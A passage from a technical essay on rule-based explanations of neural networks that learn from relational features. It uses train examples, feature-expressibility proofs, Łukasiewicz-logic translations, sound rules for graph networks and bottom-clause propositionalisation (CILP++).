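Class(X, East) ← F1(X), F2(X)
```

(The printed version has a variable for the class in place of East, presumably a slip.) The preprint contains the same rewriting. The rewritten clause is strictly more general than the original, because every train with a short closed car satisfies both features, but so does T2, which the original clause doesn't cover. If T1 is eastbound and T2 is westbound, the original clause classifies both correctly, but the rewritten clause gets T2 wrong.

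The example omits the quantifiers for simplicity, which makes the mistake easy to miss. Both feature definitions use the letter y for the car, so they appear to refer to the same car.

The paper's own definition of folding rules out the step, because a part-variable hidden inside a new feature can't also occur elsewhere in the clause. Hiding `has_car(X, Y), short(Y)` inside F1 leaves Y behind in `closed(Y)`. Writing `has_car(X, Y)` twice, once for each feature, doesn't help, because Y still occurs on both sides of the division. A correct fold has to take all three conditions together:

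```
F5(X) ← has_car(X, Y), short(Y), closed(Y)
Class(X, East) ← F5(X)
```

A later example in the journal version is a counterexample to the rewriting. Its features are "has a short car", "has a closed car", "has a long car" and "has a car that is both long and closed". The first eastbound train has the vector (1, 1, 1, 0), which means it has a long car and a closed car but no long closed car. If joining two features were the same as linking them, the last value would be 1.

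The paper's experiments don't depend on the mistake, because the program that draws features takes each definition whole from a bottom clause and never splits one clause into several features. The proof that folding preserves fidelity is also unaffected, because it applies to proxy rules, whose conditions share only X. But a reader who accepted the example would conclude that a rule over simple features can express anything the original clause expressed, which is the opposite of the 2022 paper's conclusion.

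### A test for whether a rule can express a feature

The example of two trains settled the question for F5, but a general test can settle it for any feature and any list of inputs. This test is derived from the definitions of feature and proxy rule, not taken from the 2019 or 2022 paper.

Let G be the feature in question. G implies a supplied feature Fi if Fi is true of every possible object of which G is true. Collect all the supplied features that G implies:

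Imp(G) = {Fi : G implies Fi}

Then a single proxy rule can express G exactly when the features in Imp(G), taken together, imply G.

One direction is immediate. G implies each feature in Imp(G), so if those features jointly imply G, the rule with all of them as its conditions covers exactly the objects for which G is true.

For the other direction, suppose some rule R is equivalent to G. G must imply every condition of R, so all of R's conditions belong to Imp(G). The rule that uses all of Imp(G) has R's conditions and perhaps some more. As Srinivasan and colleagues note in their 2022 paper, adding conditions to a clause can only make it more specific. The larger rule therefore covers nothing that R doesn't, so its conditions jointly imply G.

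So there is only one rule to check, however many inputs the network has. Like the least general generalisation for a neighbourhood, it is the narrowest rule that covers everything it has to. (If Imp(G) is empty, there is no such rule.)

If the background knowledge contains only facts about particular trains, and no general connections between predicates, a program can carry out the test by subsumption:

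1. Keep the supplied features whose definitions subsume the definition of G.
2. Join the definitions of these features with ρ2, using different variables for each.
3. Check whether the definition of G subsumes the joined definition.

For F5, step 1 keeps F1 and F2, and step 2 joins their bodies into `has_car(X, Y), short(Y), has_car(X, Z), closed(Z)`. In step 3, the program looks for a single variable that can stand for the car in F5. The test fails because the joined body doesn't contain `closed(Y)`, which rules out Y, or `short(Z)`, which rules out Z.

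A failed test also yields a counterexample. The joined body can be read as a list of facts about an actual train, which has a short car Y and a closed car Z. If every car must have a length and a roof type, making Y open and Z long gives T2.

Here is the test applied to four features when the inputs are F1 to F4:

| Feature G | Supplied features that G implies | Do they jointly imply G? |
|---|---|---|
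| has a short car and has a closed car | F1, F2 | yes |
| has a car that is both short and closed | F1, F2 | no (T2) |
| has a short closed car and a long open car | F1, F2, F3, F4 | no (T2) |
| has a car | none | no rule to try |

The last row shows that even a simple feature can be impossible to express. Some trains consist of a single short closed car and others of a single long open car, so having a car doesn't imply any of the four inputs. Adding any condition from the list would make a rule for "has a car" too narrow. A network's inputs can therefore be too specific for a proxy rule, as well as too general.

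The test concerns one rule whose conditions are joined by "and". Conditions with "not", and sets of rules that offer alternatives, fall outside it.

### Pairs don't add up to triples

Even if the inputs include every pair of properties that can occur on one car, the rules cannot assemble larger combinations from those pairs.

Take the properties short, closed and three-wheeled. T3 has one car, which has all three. T4 has three cars, each with two:

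| Train | Car | Short | Closed | Three-wheeled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T3 | only car | yes | yes | yes |
| T4 | first car | yes | yes | no |
| T4 | second car | no | yes | yes |
| T4 | third car | yes | no | yes |

T4 has a short closed car, a closed three-wheeled car and a short three-wheeled car. It therefore satisfies each property and each pair of properties, but none of its cars has all three. Suppose a rule that uses only single properties and pairs expresses "has a car that is short, closed and three-wheeled". The rule must cover T3, so it can use only features that are true of T3. All of those features are also true of T4, so the rule wrongly covers T4.

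The construction works for any number of properties n. The train has n cars, each lacking a different one of the properties and having all the others. Every combination of up to n − 1 properties occurs on some car, but no car has all n. Supplying all the triples as inputs therefore isn't enough to express the quadruples, and the same holds for larger combinations.

This affects any method that limits the size of the features it draws. Under Dash's limit of three conditions, for example, `has_car` would use one, so no input could require three properties of one car, and no rule over such inputs could either. How much a limit excludes depends on the predicates. If the background knowledge has a single predicate for "short and closed", three conditions are enough to require that a car is short, closed and has one more property.

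### How many features a network would need

Features about pairs of properties can't express features about triples, and features about triples can't express features about quadruples. Suppose cars have k independent properties, so that a car can have any combination of them, and a train can have any collection of cars. For each non-empty set S of properties, let G_S be the feature "one car has all the properties in S". There are 2ᵏ − 1 such features. It follows from the definitions that a rule can't express any one of them from all the others, so covering every combination with inputs of this kind takes all 2ᵏ − 1.

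A small case shows how the proof works. Let k = 3, with the properties short, closed and three-wheeled, and let S be the pair short and closed. Train U has two cars, one that is only short and one that is only closed. Train V has the same two cars and one more, which is short and closed but not three-wheeled. Their features are:

| One car has... | U | V |
|---|---|---|
| short | 1 | 1 |
| closed | 1 | 1 |
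| three-wheeled | 0 | 0 |
| short and closed | 0 | 1 |
| short and three-wheeled | 0 | 0 |
| closed and three-wheeled | 0 | 0 |
| short, closed and three-wheeled | 0 | 0 |

The extra car changes only the feature for S. A rule that uses only the other six features covers both trains or neither, so it can't be equivalent to a feature that is true of V and false of U.

The general proof follows the same steps:

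1. Choose any non-empty set S. For each property in S, give train U a car that has every other property in S and nothing else. (If S has only one property, U has a single car with no properties.)
2. No car of U has all of S, so G_S is false of U. For every smaller non-empty set inside S, some car of U has all its properties, so the feature for that set is true of U.
3. Make train V by adding to U a car with exactly the properties in S. Now G_S is true.
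4. The features for the smaller sets inside S were true already and stay true. Any set that isn't inside S contains a property that neither the new car nor any of the old ones has, so its feature is false of both trains.
5. U and V therefore differ on G_S and on no other feature. No rule over the other features can express G_S.

The proof applies to every S, so none of the 2ᵏ − 1 features can be left out. With ten properties, 1,023 of the 1,024 possible connected features must be supplied as inputs. The exception is "has a car", which carries no information if every train has one.

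Choosing different inputs, such as larger features that describe several cars at once, would not reduce the number needed. In this language, every feature definition is a conjunction of features of the form G_S, possibly along with "has a car". If a rule is equivalent to G_S, then one of its inputs must contain G_S as a component, because U and V would otherwise agree on the whole rule. That input implies G_S. But G_S also implies every condition of the rule, including that input, so the two are equivalent. Any adequate list of inputs must therefore contain each of the 2ᵏ − 1 features or an equivalent. For example, "has a short closed car and has a long car" cannot replace F5. It implies F5, but it also requires a long car, and a rule cannot remove that requirement.

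The number of inputs required grows quickly with the number of independent properties. Thirteen properties require 8,191 inputs, more than the roughly 7,100 in the largest network of the 2019 experiments, and 20 require more than a million. The growth is this fast even with a single kind of part and no chains of relations from one part to the next.

Real properties are seldom independent. A car can't be both short and long, for example, so many combinations are impossible. If there are m attributes with two values each, such as length and roof type, a feature can require either value of each attribute or leave it open, which gives 3ᵐ combinations. For length and roof type, that is 9, the number of connected features in the small trains language. One combination leaves every attribute open and means "has a car". The other 3ᵐ − 1 must all be inputs, for much the same reason as before. For any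 of these features, we can construct a train with one car for each value the feature requires, where that car has the opposite value but meets all the other requirements. The train then has every smaller combination but not the full one. Ten such attributes have 20 values and need 59,048 inputs. That is far fewer than the 1,048,575 needed for 20 independent properties, but still far too many for the datasets of a few hundred molecules that these networks learn from.

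These totals apply if every combination must be expressible. The rule for a single prediction may need only one combination, but the inputs must be fixed before the network is trained, when nobody knows which combination a later explanation will need.

### When joining is enough

Conditions on the object itself, such as a molecule's weight or the result of a laboratory test, need no link because they contain no part-variable. All the conditions of a proxy rule share X, so a rule can combine properties of the whole object freely. The problem therefore doesn't arise with an ordinary table of data, such as a list of patients with their ages and blood pressures.

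The gap also disappears if every train has exactly one car. Any car the rule mentions is then the same car, so "has a short car and has a closed car" means that this car is both short and closed. Determinate relations, which always have exactly one output, likewise guarantee that copies of the same part-variable refer to the same part.

The test is whether two different parts could satisfy the two conditions. Allowing a train only one short car and only one closed car does not rule this out. T2 meets both limits, but its short car and its closed car are different cars.

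Sometimes one property guarantees another. If every closed car were short, "has a closed car" would mean the same as "has a short closed car", so F2 alone would express F5. The expressibility test would show this, provided that "implies" takes the restriction on cars into account. Subsumption alone would not show this, because it compares only the definitions.

The rule "F1 and F2" gives the same answers as F5 on any collection of trains that contains no train like T2, which has a short car and a closed car but no short closed car. The two features still differ in meaning and may give different answers on a new train. Similarly, in a neighbourhood of three or five compounds, such as those in the mutagenesis and carcinogenicity experiments, a joined rule can easily have perfect fidelity without being equivalent to the linked feature.

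The most general way to make joining sufficient is to supply every connected feature as an input, because any feature definition divides into connected groups that share only X. A proxy rule then needs one condition for each group. For example, "has a short closed car and a long open car" divides into "has a short closed car" and "has a long open car", so a rule with two conditions is enough if both are inputs. If the rule has to express only one particular feature, the network needs only that feature's groups as inputs.

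With inputs of this kind, the relations are worked out before any rule is learned. Lavrač and Flach made a related point in 2001, arguing that simple propositional rule learners can solve even complex relational tasks if enough effort goes into constructing the features first. In the 2019 paper, Srinivasan and colleagues note that the network built by França and colleagues uses inputs from the connected class, while Lodhi's inputs, like their own, come from the least restricted class. Connected inputs don't guarantee that joining is sufficient. F1 to F4 are all connected but can't express F5, so the inputs must include the particular connected feature that the explanation needs.

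### Deciding which conditions belong together

The division into groups works only if it keeps together all the conditions that share a part-variable. The dependency graph doesn't reliably show which conditions these are. In an appendix to their 2022 paper, Srinivasan and colleagues define the connected class using the graph's components, which are the pieces that have no path between them. But the graph has an arrow between two conditions only if one outputs a variable that the other takes as an input. Outputting the same variable doesn't create an arrow between them.

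Suppose the modes include `first_car(+train, -car)` and `last_car(+train, -car)`, and take the feature:

```
p(X) ← first_car(X, Y), last_car(X, Y)
```

The same Y stands in both conditions, so the feature means that the train's first car is also its last. In other words, the train has exactly one car. Both conditions take X and output Y, and neither takes Y as an input. Apart from their arrows from the head, they are unconnected in the graph:

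```
        ┌──> first_car(X, Y)
p(X) ───┤
        └──> last_car(X, Y)
```

Someone relying on the graph would split this definition into two features, "has a first car" and "has a last car". Both are true of every train with at least one car. A proxy rule that used them would cover T1 and T2, which have two cars each, although the original feature is false of both.

Grouping conditions by the variables they share avoids the error. The two conditions share Y, so they form one group, and the network has to receive the whole definition as a single input. The same method works for equalities. In the clause `has_car(X, Y), short(Y), has_car(X, Z), closed(Z), Y = Z`, the equality shares Y with the conditions on the short car and Z with the conditions on the closed car, so all five conditions form one group. Without the equality, the other four form two groups, and joining the groups is enough.

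## Is the limit in the rule or in the network?

A proxy rule over "has a short car", "has a closed car", "has a long car" and "has an open car" (F1 to F4) can't express F5, "has a car that is both short and closed". But the network that the rule imitates receives only the same four values, so it may lack F5 as well. A proxy can fall short of a concept for two reasons. The first is an input limit, where the supplied features don't contain the necessary information, so no model that uses them can recover it. The second is a rule-form limit, where the network computes something from its inputs that the permitted kind of rule can't express.

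### Three hundred trains with one vector

A network of this kind predicts N(x) = g(FV(x)), where g is the function its trained layers compute. If FV(a) = FV(b), then N(a) = N(b), regardless of how many layers the network has or how long it trains. The same holds for a proxy rule, because its conditions are entries of the vector. With F1 to F4 as inputs, T1 and T2 both have the vector (1, 1, 1, 1), so neither the network nor the rule can separate them.

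Suppose a dataset contains 300 trains with this vector, and a train is eastbound exactly when it has a short closed car. Of the 300, 180 have one and 120 don't. The network predicts East for the vector, and the proxy rule is "East if F1 and F2".

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Rule and network (fidelity) | 300 of 300 |
| Network and true class (accuracy) | 180 of 300 |
| Rule and true class | 180 of 300 |

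More training can't help, because any function of the vector gives all 300 trains the same answer and East is already the more common class. In general, if n(v, c) is the number of objects with vector v and true class c, the highest accuracy that any model over these inputs can reach on n objects is

(1/n) × Σ max n(v, c)

where the maximum is over the classes and the sum is over the vectors.

The problem may be visible in the network's probabilities. If the network predicts East with probability p for each of these trains, the usual training loss on them is −180 log p − 120 log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.6. A proxy rule records only the predicted class, so the explanation leaves this probability out.

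### Inputs that stand in for a missing feature

Networks often do better than this because other inputs are correlated with the missing one. Suppose the inputs also include F6, "has a car with three wheels", which is true of 170 of the 180 trains with a short closed car and 12 of the other 120.

The 300 trains now have only two distinct vectors between them. F6 is true of 182 trains, 170 of them eastbound, and false of 118, 10 of them eastbound. The most accurate network predicts East for the first group and West for the second, which is right for 170 + 108 = 278 trains, or 93%. The rule "East if F6" matches this network's predictions on all 300 trains, so its fidelity is 100%.

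This rule correctly identifies the input that the network uses, but not what makes a train eastbound. Its perfect fidelity doesn't show that the network uses wheels as a proxy for a short closed car. If the correlation changed so that half of the trains in each group had three-wheeled cars, the network would be right for only 90 + 60 = 150 trains, while the rule would still match the network on all 300.

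A network with thousands of randomly drawn inputs may have dozens of partial substitutes for one missing relation. The rule can then list several conditions with no obvious connection. This fits Ross King's suggestion that odd mixtures may approximate something the available predicates can't easily express.

### Negation and alternatives

The form of a rule can limit what it expresses even when the inputs contain everything the network needs. The small network from the earlier example predicts East when 2f1 + 2f2 + f3 − f4 > 3, which is exactly when "f1, f2 and f3" or "f1, f2 and not f4" holds. If f1 or f2 is 0, the sum is at most 3 and the network predicts West. If both are 1, the sum is 4 + f3 − f4, which exceeds 3 unless f3 is 0 and f4 is 1.

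Rules without negation are monotone, meaning that changing an input from 0 to 1 can make a rule apply but can never stop it from applying. The network is not monotone, because f4 has a negative weight and turning f4 on can change the output from East to West.

In relational terms, "not f4" means that the train has no open car, which the language of the feature definitions can't express either. A network can therefore compute properties that the language defining its inputs can't express, even while it lacks properties that the language can express, such as F5.

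A single rule can fail to express alternatives even when no negation is involved. If every car is either short or long, a network can detect "has a car" by checking whether f1 + f3 > 0.5. No single proxy rule over F1 to F4 can express this, but the two rules "East if f1" and "East if f3" can together.

### At least five of ten

Some functions have exact rules that are too long to be useful. Suppose a network has ten inputs and predicts East when at least five are 1. One unit can compute this by checking whether f1 + f2 + ... + f10 > 4.5.

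A negation-free rule that covers a vector with exactly five 1s can use only those five features. It must use all five, because a rule with fewer conditions would also cover a vector with only four 1s, for which the network predicts West. Each set of five features therefore needs its own rule, which makes C(10, 5) = 252 rules.

Allowing "not" in the conditions doesn't shorten the list. If one rule covered two different vectors with five 1s each, it would also cover the vector that has 1s only where both do, and that vector has at most four 1s.

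Allowing intermediate definitions helps. Let c(i, j) mean "at least j of the first i features are true". It holds if c(i − 1, j) holds, or if c(i − 1, j − 1) holds and feature i is true. Building up to c(10, 5) takes 55 clauses with at most two conditions each. The structured explanations of 2019 can't do this, because each invented feature has a single definition with no alternatives. TREPAN's tests can express the whole function in one line, as "at least five of these ten".

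### How a missing input can create a need for negation

Return to the inputs F1 to F4, and assume that every car is either short or long and either closed or open. Four vectors have both a short car and a closed car:

| Vector | What it implies | Short closed car? |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | every car is short and closed | yes |
| (1, 1, 1, 0) | every car is closed, and one is short | yes |
| (1, 1, 0, 1) | every car is short, and one is closed | yes |
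| (1, 1, 1, 1) | there are cars of all four descriptions | unknown |

So these inputs determine F5 for some trains, although no negation-free rule can use that information. Only the last vector leaves F5 undetermined.

If 180 of the 300 trains with the last vector, (1, 1, 1, 1), are eastbound, the most accurate network predicts East for all four vectors, and "F1 and F2" matches it exactly. If only 120 are eastbound, the most accurate network predicts West for (1, 1, 1, 1) and East for the other three. An exact description of that network is "East if either 'F1, F2 and not F3' or 'F1, F2 and not F4' holds". If F5 were among the inputs, the description would be "East if F5", so the rule needs negation here only because the network lacks that input.

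### Tests that separate the two limits

Three checks can show where the trouble lies. They follow from the definitions and don't require access to the network's weights.

1. **Compare true classes within each vector.** Mixed classes mean that no model over these inputs can classify every object correctly, unless the labels contain errors. To test a particular concept, such as F5, compute its value for each object from the background knowledge. If the value varies within a vector, the inputs don't determine the concept.
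2. **Look at the network's errors on unmixed vectors.** If all the objects with a vector belong to one class and the network predicts another, the inputs were sufficient for those objects and the training was at fault.
3. **Compare the rule and the network across vectors.** Both give one answer per vector, so a missing input can't explain a disagreement between them. Either the rule form is too weak or the search missed a better rule.

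Comparing pairs of vectors also helps with the third check. If every feature active in a vector v is also active in a vector w, but the network predicts East for v and West for w, then no set of negation-free rules can match the network. For the small threshold network, (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 1) are such a pair. If there is no such pair, a matching set can be built with one rule for each East vector, using all its active features as conditions. That set may be very long, and the Lgg test can show whether one rule would be enough.

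The first check is weak when there are many inputs. In the carcinogenicity data, with about 5,400 inputs, a compound had on average only three neighbours within a distance of 5, so exact duplicates must be rare. If every compound has its own vector, there are no mixed groups, even if the inputs omit the relation that matters, and the network can fit the training labels by memorising incidental differences.

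### Translating the network itself

A surrogate learned from predictions can miss part of the network's function, so some researchers try to translate the network directly. However, a translation described as exact may still rely on a surrogate. In *From MLPs to Logic*, Alsowail, Ho and Mackie (2026) train a decision tree to imitate a multilayer perceptron, then translate the tree into logical specifications. They call this an "exact translation" of the network, but explain later in the paper that only the step from the tree to the rules is exact.

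Alsowail and colleagues tested the method on two medical tasks with non-relational inputs. For breast cancer, the tree gave 14 rules with an accuracy of 0.89, compared with 0.94 for the network. For diabetes, it gave 31 rules with an accuracy of 0.72, compared with 0.77. They define fidelity but report no value for it. With two classes, the rules and the network disagree exactly where one is right and the other is wrong, so fidelity on the breast cancer task could be anywhere from 0.83 to 0.95.

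They then shortened the rule sets. Four breast cancer rules reached an accuracy of 0.92, higher than the full set of 14. This makes them a better classifier, but we can infer little from the gain about whether they are closer to the network. The method also rebuilds the rules as a new network that is guaranteed to follow them, but this guarantee doesn't cover the original perceptron.

Exact translations exist, but they use a richer logic. In Łukasiewicz logic, a statement can have any truth value from 0 to 1. Negation turns v into 1 − v, and the operation ⊕ adds two values and caps the sum at 1, much as a unit adds its inputs and applies a cut-off.

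In *A polynomial-size logical twin for neural networks*, Preto and Finger (2026) use this logic to describe networks with inputs between 0 and 1 and the common activation function max(0, z) in the hidden layers. They write formulas for each neuron and further formulas to connect the neurons. Together, the formulas give the same output as the network for every input. Their total size grows polynomially with the size of the network, while two earlier constructions could grow exponentially.

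Their way of defining fractions also shortens "at least five of ten". Side formulas can fix Half at 0.5 and make each Zi equal to a tenth of fi. The function is then one formula:

```
Half → (Z1 ⊕ Z2 ⊕ ... ⊕ Z10)
```

The right-hand side is a tenth of the number of active features. An implication is fully true exactly when its right-hand side is at least as true as its left, so this one is fully true exactly when at least five features are active.

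Such a formula is compact, but a chemist would not find it easy to read, and a network with hundreds of neurons needs a correspondingly large description. Preto and Finger acknowledge that large formulas may not be interpretable and see formal verification as a more immediate use, for example proving that small changes to an input can't alter the prediction.

Several related results show what an exact translation from network to logic requires. Heiman, Kuusisto and Turunen (2026), in *Neural networks as fuzzy logic formulas*, prove that networks with rational weights have the same expressive power as Łukasiewicz logic with a constant for every rational truth value, once the network's values are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) gives each node a formula through rewriting steps that preserve the function. *Extracting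 Formulae in Many-Valued Logic from Deep Neural Networks* (2024) finds that its method tends to produce shorter formulas for deep networks.

Another way to get short formulas is to restrict the network. In *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026), training pushes the parameters towards a few permitted values that correspond to logical operations. On MONK-3, a standard test problem, the resulting network reduced to a two-input formula that classified 97.2% of cases correctly.

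Weights can also be informative without an exact translation. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) trained networks on randomly chosen Boolean formulas, then tried to recover the formulas from the first layer by pairing inputs whose weights had the most closely correlated absolute values. With enough training data, this method almost always recovered the whole formula, but this is an experimental result for known kinds of formula, not a guarantee.

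Translating a network exactly into rules removes the limit set by the form of the rules, but not the limit set by the network's inputs. For example, an exact translation of the network with inputs F1 to F4 still predicts East for all 300 trains.

### Rules that hold on every dataset

Soundness is a weaker guarantee than exactness. A rule is sound for a network if, on every possible dataset, the network predicts everything the rule derives. It is complete if, on every possible dataset, the rule derives everything the network predicts, and equivalent to the network if it is both sound and complete. In the five-of-ten example, the rule "f1, f2, f3, f4 and f5" is sound but far from complete, since it covers only 32 of the 638 vectors for which the network predicts East.

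The rule with the highest local fidelity may not be sound. For the small threshold network, "f1 and f2" had perfect fidelity in the train's neighbourhood but is unsound because it fails at (1, 1, 0, 1). The rule "f1, f2 and f3" is sound, but its fidelity in that neighbourhood was only 4 of 5.

Much recent work on soundness concerns graph neural networks, which take objects and relations as input instead of a prepared feature vector. Each object starts with a list of its own properties, and each layer combines that list with those of related objects. In *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules*, Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024) studied networks that add up the neighbours' values and predict missing facts in a database. They looked for sound rules in Datalog, a negation-free language of clauses much like those used here.

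The networks trained in the standard way had no sound rules because of their negative weights, as with f4 above. If some kind of neighbour lowers the output, adding enough of them reverses the prediction even though the rule's conditions still hold. Morris and colleagues proved that this could happen for every output of these networks.

They also trained versions with every negative weight set to zero. These networks are monotone, meaning that adding facts can't undo a prediction. A program can therefore check a rule by running the network on a small dataset that contains only the rule's conditions. It repeats the check for the different ways in which variables can refer to the same object. The researchers had created some of the data with known rules, so they could count how many of the rules without negation were sound for each network. The table gives the percentages.

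| Rules behind the data | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, no negative weights | Known rules sound, standard | Known rules sound, no negative weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "if R then S" | 98.87 | 98.75 | 0 | 100 |
| "if R then S", with many more consequences | 99.66 | 99.67 | 0 | 98 |
| "if R then S" and "if R and not S then T" | 89.0 | 66.87 | 0 | 52 |

The restriction reduces performance very little when the data follow monotone rules, but a great deal when they involve negation. Setting only the smaller weights to zero gave intermediate results. On the data in the last row, one such network was 69.59% accurate, and 30% of the known rules were sound for it.

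Morris and colleagues conclude that high accuracy is a doubtful sign that a network has learned the rules. That seems right, but soundness is also a strict standard. The dataset that refutes a rule may contain far more neighbours than ever occur in practice, much as some feature vectors describe impossible trains, so an unsound rule can still agree with the network on all realistic data.

Averaging produces a stricter limit. Morris and Horrocks (2025), in *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks*, construct a network that makes a prediction exactly when at least half of an object's neighbours have a certain property. No first-order formula can define this condition, even with negation and alternatives. A long formula can express "at least five of ten" because the number of inputs is fixed, but an object can have any number of neighbours.

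They also prove that, if the weights are non-negative, sound monotone rules for such networks reduce to rules that contain no conditions on a related object. For trains, "East if it has a car that is short and closed" can be sound only if "East if it has a car" is sound too. This is because adding thousands of cars without those properties to a train with a short closed car brings the average close to zero. If the network still predicts East, the first car's properties weren't needed.

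Morris and Horrocks explain individual predictions with rules that can also limit how many neighbours an object has. A rule for T1 might require exactly two cars, one short and closed and the other long and open. Every prediction has a sound rule of this kind, but the rule describes the object's whole surroundings. On LUBM, a test dataset about universities, these rules averaged 25 conditions. Trying simpler rules first reduced the average to 11. Banning negative weights lowered the network's accuracy on this dataset from 97.1% to 91.5%.

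Some of the sound rules were absurd. One had no conditions and classified everything as a publication. It correctly explained the network's behaviour, but the network was badly trained. Morris and Horrocks trace this to publications in LUBM having no incoming relations.

### Should a proxy express what its network lacks?

When Srinivasan and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the 2019 rules are incomplete unless the network receives certain features as inputs, they were describing the rules. For F5, the same incompleteness affects the network. A proxy that could link the two conditions would not explain the network with inputs F1 to F4 any better:

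| Rule for East | Fidelity to the network | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| has a short car and has a closed car | 300 of 300 | 180 of 300 |
| has a car that is both short and closed | 180 of 300 | 300 of 300 |

The linked rule is right for someone who wants to know which trains go east, but that person could learn it from the true classes without any network. For someone checking the network, the linked rule would hide the 120 trains that the network gets wrong. The fault lies in the choice of inputs, and the joined rule is correct without the link.

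For "has a car" or "at least five of ten", however, the limit is in the rule. The inputs determine these concepts and the network computes them, so a single conjunctive rule that fails to express them does not adequately describe the network.

Correlated inputs make the judgement harder. The network that relied on three-wheeled cars agrees with the linked rule on 278 of the 300 trains, although it never received F5. "Has a short closed car" might be a helpful summary of what the network has learned to approximate, especially if the alternative is a dozen unrelated conditions. But it predicts the network's behaviour only while the correlation holds, and it leaves out the network's dependence on wheels. "East if F6" has higher fidelity and lets an inspector see which change in the trains would make the network fail.

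## Can more inputs, or rules learned over the original relations, remove the limit?

The obvious remedy for a network that lacks the feature "has a car that is both short and closed" (F5) is to add it as an input, which Srinivasan and colleagues allowed for in 2022. T1 and T2 then have different feature vectors, so the network can learn to separate them and a proxy rule can express the difference in one condition. But covering every combination of k independent properties takes 2ᵏ − 1 inputs, so in practice a program has to select which combinations to include.

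The other remedy keeps the inputs unchanged and uses ILP to learn rules over the parts and their relations, with the network's predictions as labels. Researchers have developed this approach mainly for networks that classify images.

### What a random draw can miss

The random drawing procedure copies conditions from a bottom clause with their shared variables intact, so it can produce F5, but only by chance. Suppose a train has four cars, one of them short and closed, and the background knowledge gives ten properties for each car. More than a trillion subsets of the conditions in the train's bottom clause make sense as features, and only a few of them mean F5. Even 10,000 draws, the limit in the 2019 experiments, would almost certainly miss it.

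Limiting feature length rules out larger combinations but makes short ones more likely to be drawn. With at most three conditions, as in one of Dash's settings, only 354 subsets remain, including F5. If all are equally likely, 1,000 draws from trains like this one would miss F5 about 6% of the time. Rare structures are easier to miss. If only one training train in 50 has a short closed car, 10,000 draws would still miss F5 about 57% of the time.

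Lodhi's original method, in which an ILP program chooses the features, depends less on luck. A search for clauses that separate T1 from T2 favors building F5, because the simple features don't separate them. But the choice depends on the training labels, so the program may leave out a relation that doesn't help classify the training examples, even if a later explanation needs it.

*Propositionalization and Embeddings* describes a variant that skips the selection step. The network learns directly from the large, sparse table that a method called Wordification produces from a relational database. This avoids discarding useful columns, but the network still gets only the combinations in the table.

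### Turning bottom clauses into inputs

Bottom-clause propositionalisation, the method behind CILP++, builds a bottom clause for every example and turns each distinct condition into an input, rather than drawing features at random. França and colleagues illustrate it with a small family. Mom1 is the mother of daughter1, daughter1 is the wife of husband1, and daughter2 is the wife of husband2. The positive example is that mom1 is the mother-in-law of husband1, and the negative example is that daughter1 is the mother-in-law of husband2.

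1. Build a bottom clause for each example, including the negative one. With A and B for the two people in the example, the positive example gives the conditions `mother(A, C), wife(C, B)` and the negative one gives `wife(A, C)`.
2. List the distinct conditions. There are three, so the network has three inputs.
3. For each example, write 1 for every condition in its own bottom clause and 0 for the rest. The vectors are (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1).

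In a deep relational machine, each input has its own existential quantifier ("there is"). Here, the values come from a single clause in which C stands for one person throughout, so if `mother(A, C)` and `wife(C, B)` are both 1, they concern the same person.

The trains show why this link is fragile. Suppose the program uses Y for the first car it reads and Z for the second. The last column shows T1 again with its two cars in the opposite order.

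| Condition | T1 | T2 | T1, cars reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| `has_car(X, Y)` | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| `short(Y)` | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| `closed(Y)` | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| `long(Y)` | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `open(Y)` | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| `has_car(X, Z)` | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| `short(Z)` | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `closed(Z)` | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| `long(Z)` | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| `open(Z)` | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The rule "East if `short(Y)` and `closed(Y)`" correctly covers T1 but not T2. But it fails to cover T1 when the cars are listed in reverse order. The inputs have in effect become "the first car is short", "the second car is short" and so on, so F5 needs a separate rule for each position.

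França and colleagues' later version, which keeps together all conditions that share a part-variable, can avoid this. T1 then has the inputs "has a short closed car" and "has a long open car", the first of which is F5. This works only because the facts describe only a car's length and roof. If they also included whether a car has two wheels or three, the inputs for short closed cars would be "has a short, closed, two-wheeled car" and "has a short, closed, three-wheeled car". F5 is true if either input is true, but a single proxy rule can't express "or". With ten two-valued attributes, including length and roof, there are 2⁸ = 256 kinds of short closed car, and F5 could need a rule for each.

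The 2013 experiments used the ungrouped version. This table compares one of the CILP++ settings with Aleph, the ILP program:

| Dataset | Examples | Inputs | CILP++ accuracy (%) | Aleph accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenesis | 188 | 1,115 | 91.7 | 80.9 |
| KRK (chess endgames) | 996 | 60 | 98.3 | 99.6 |
| UW-CSE (a university department) | 339 | 430 | 66.2 | 84.9 |
| Alzheimer's, amine | 686 | 1,090 | 79.0 | 78.7 |
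| Alzheimer's, acetyl | 1,236 | 1,363 | 63.6 | 69.5 |
| Alzheimer's, memory | 642 | 1,052 | 60.4 | 68.6 |
| Alzheimer's, toxic | 886 | 1,319 | 79.9 | 80.5 |

CILP++ and Aleph were comparable overall, but the gap between them varied a lot by dataset. CILP++ was about 11 points better on mutagenesis and about 19 points worse on UW-CSE. On the acetyl data, CILP++ took 4 hours 20 minutes with this setting, while Aleph took just over 8 hours.

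They also compared these inputs with those of RSD, a method that builds each feature from a group of conditions. The best inputs for prediction depend on the learner. On mutagenesis, a network reached 89% with the bottom-clause inputs and 68% with RSD's, while the decision-tree program C4.5 reached 85% with the bottom-clause inputs and 88% with RSD's.

### What the extra inputs cost

On UW-CSE, França and colleagues limited bottom clauses to a depth of 1 because deeper ones were too large. They acknowledge that this lost a lot of information, since the network never received a person's relations to someone two steps away. On two of the Alzheimer's datasets they could use deeper clauses, but raising the limit from 3 to 5 didn't improve accuracy. They suggest that the deeper clauses added redundant features along with useful ones.

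A program can also remove inputs afterwards. França and colleagues tried a statistical filter that favours features that are informative about the class but don't repeat one another. In one setting, it removed 90% of the inputs on two Alzheimer's datasets and reduced accuracy by less than 2%, although the whole process took longer. In another setting, accuracy on one of these datasets fell by more than 10%.

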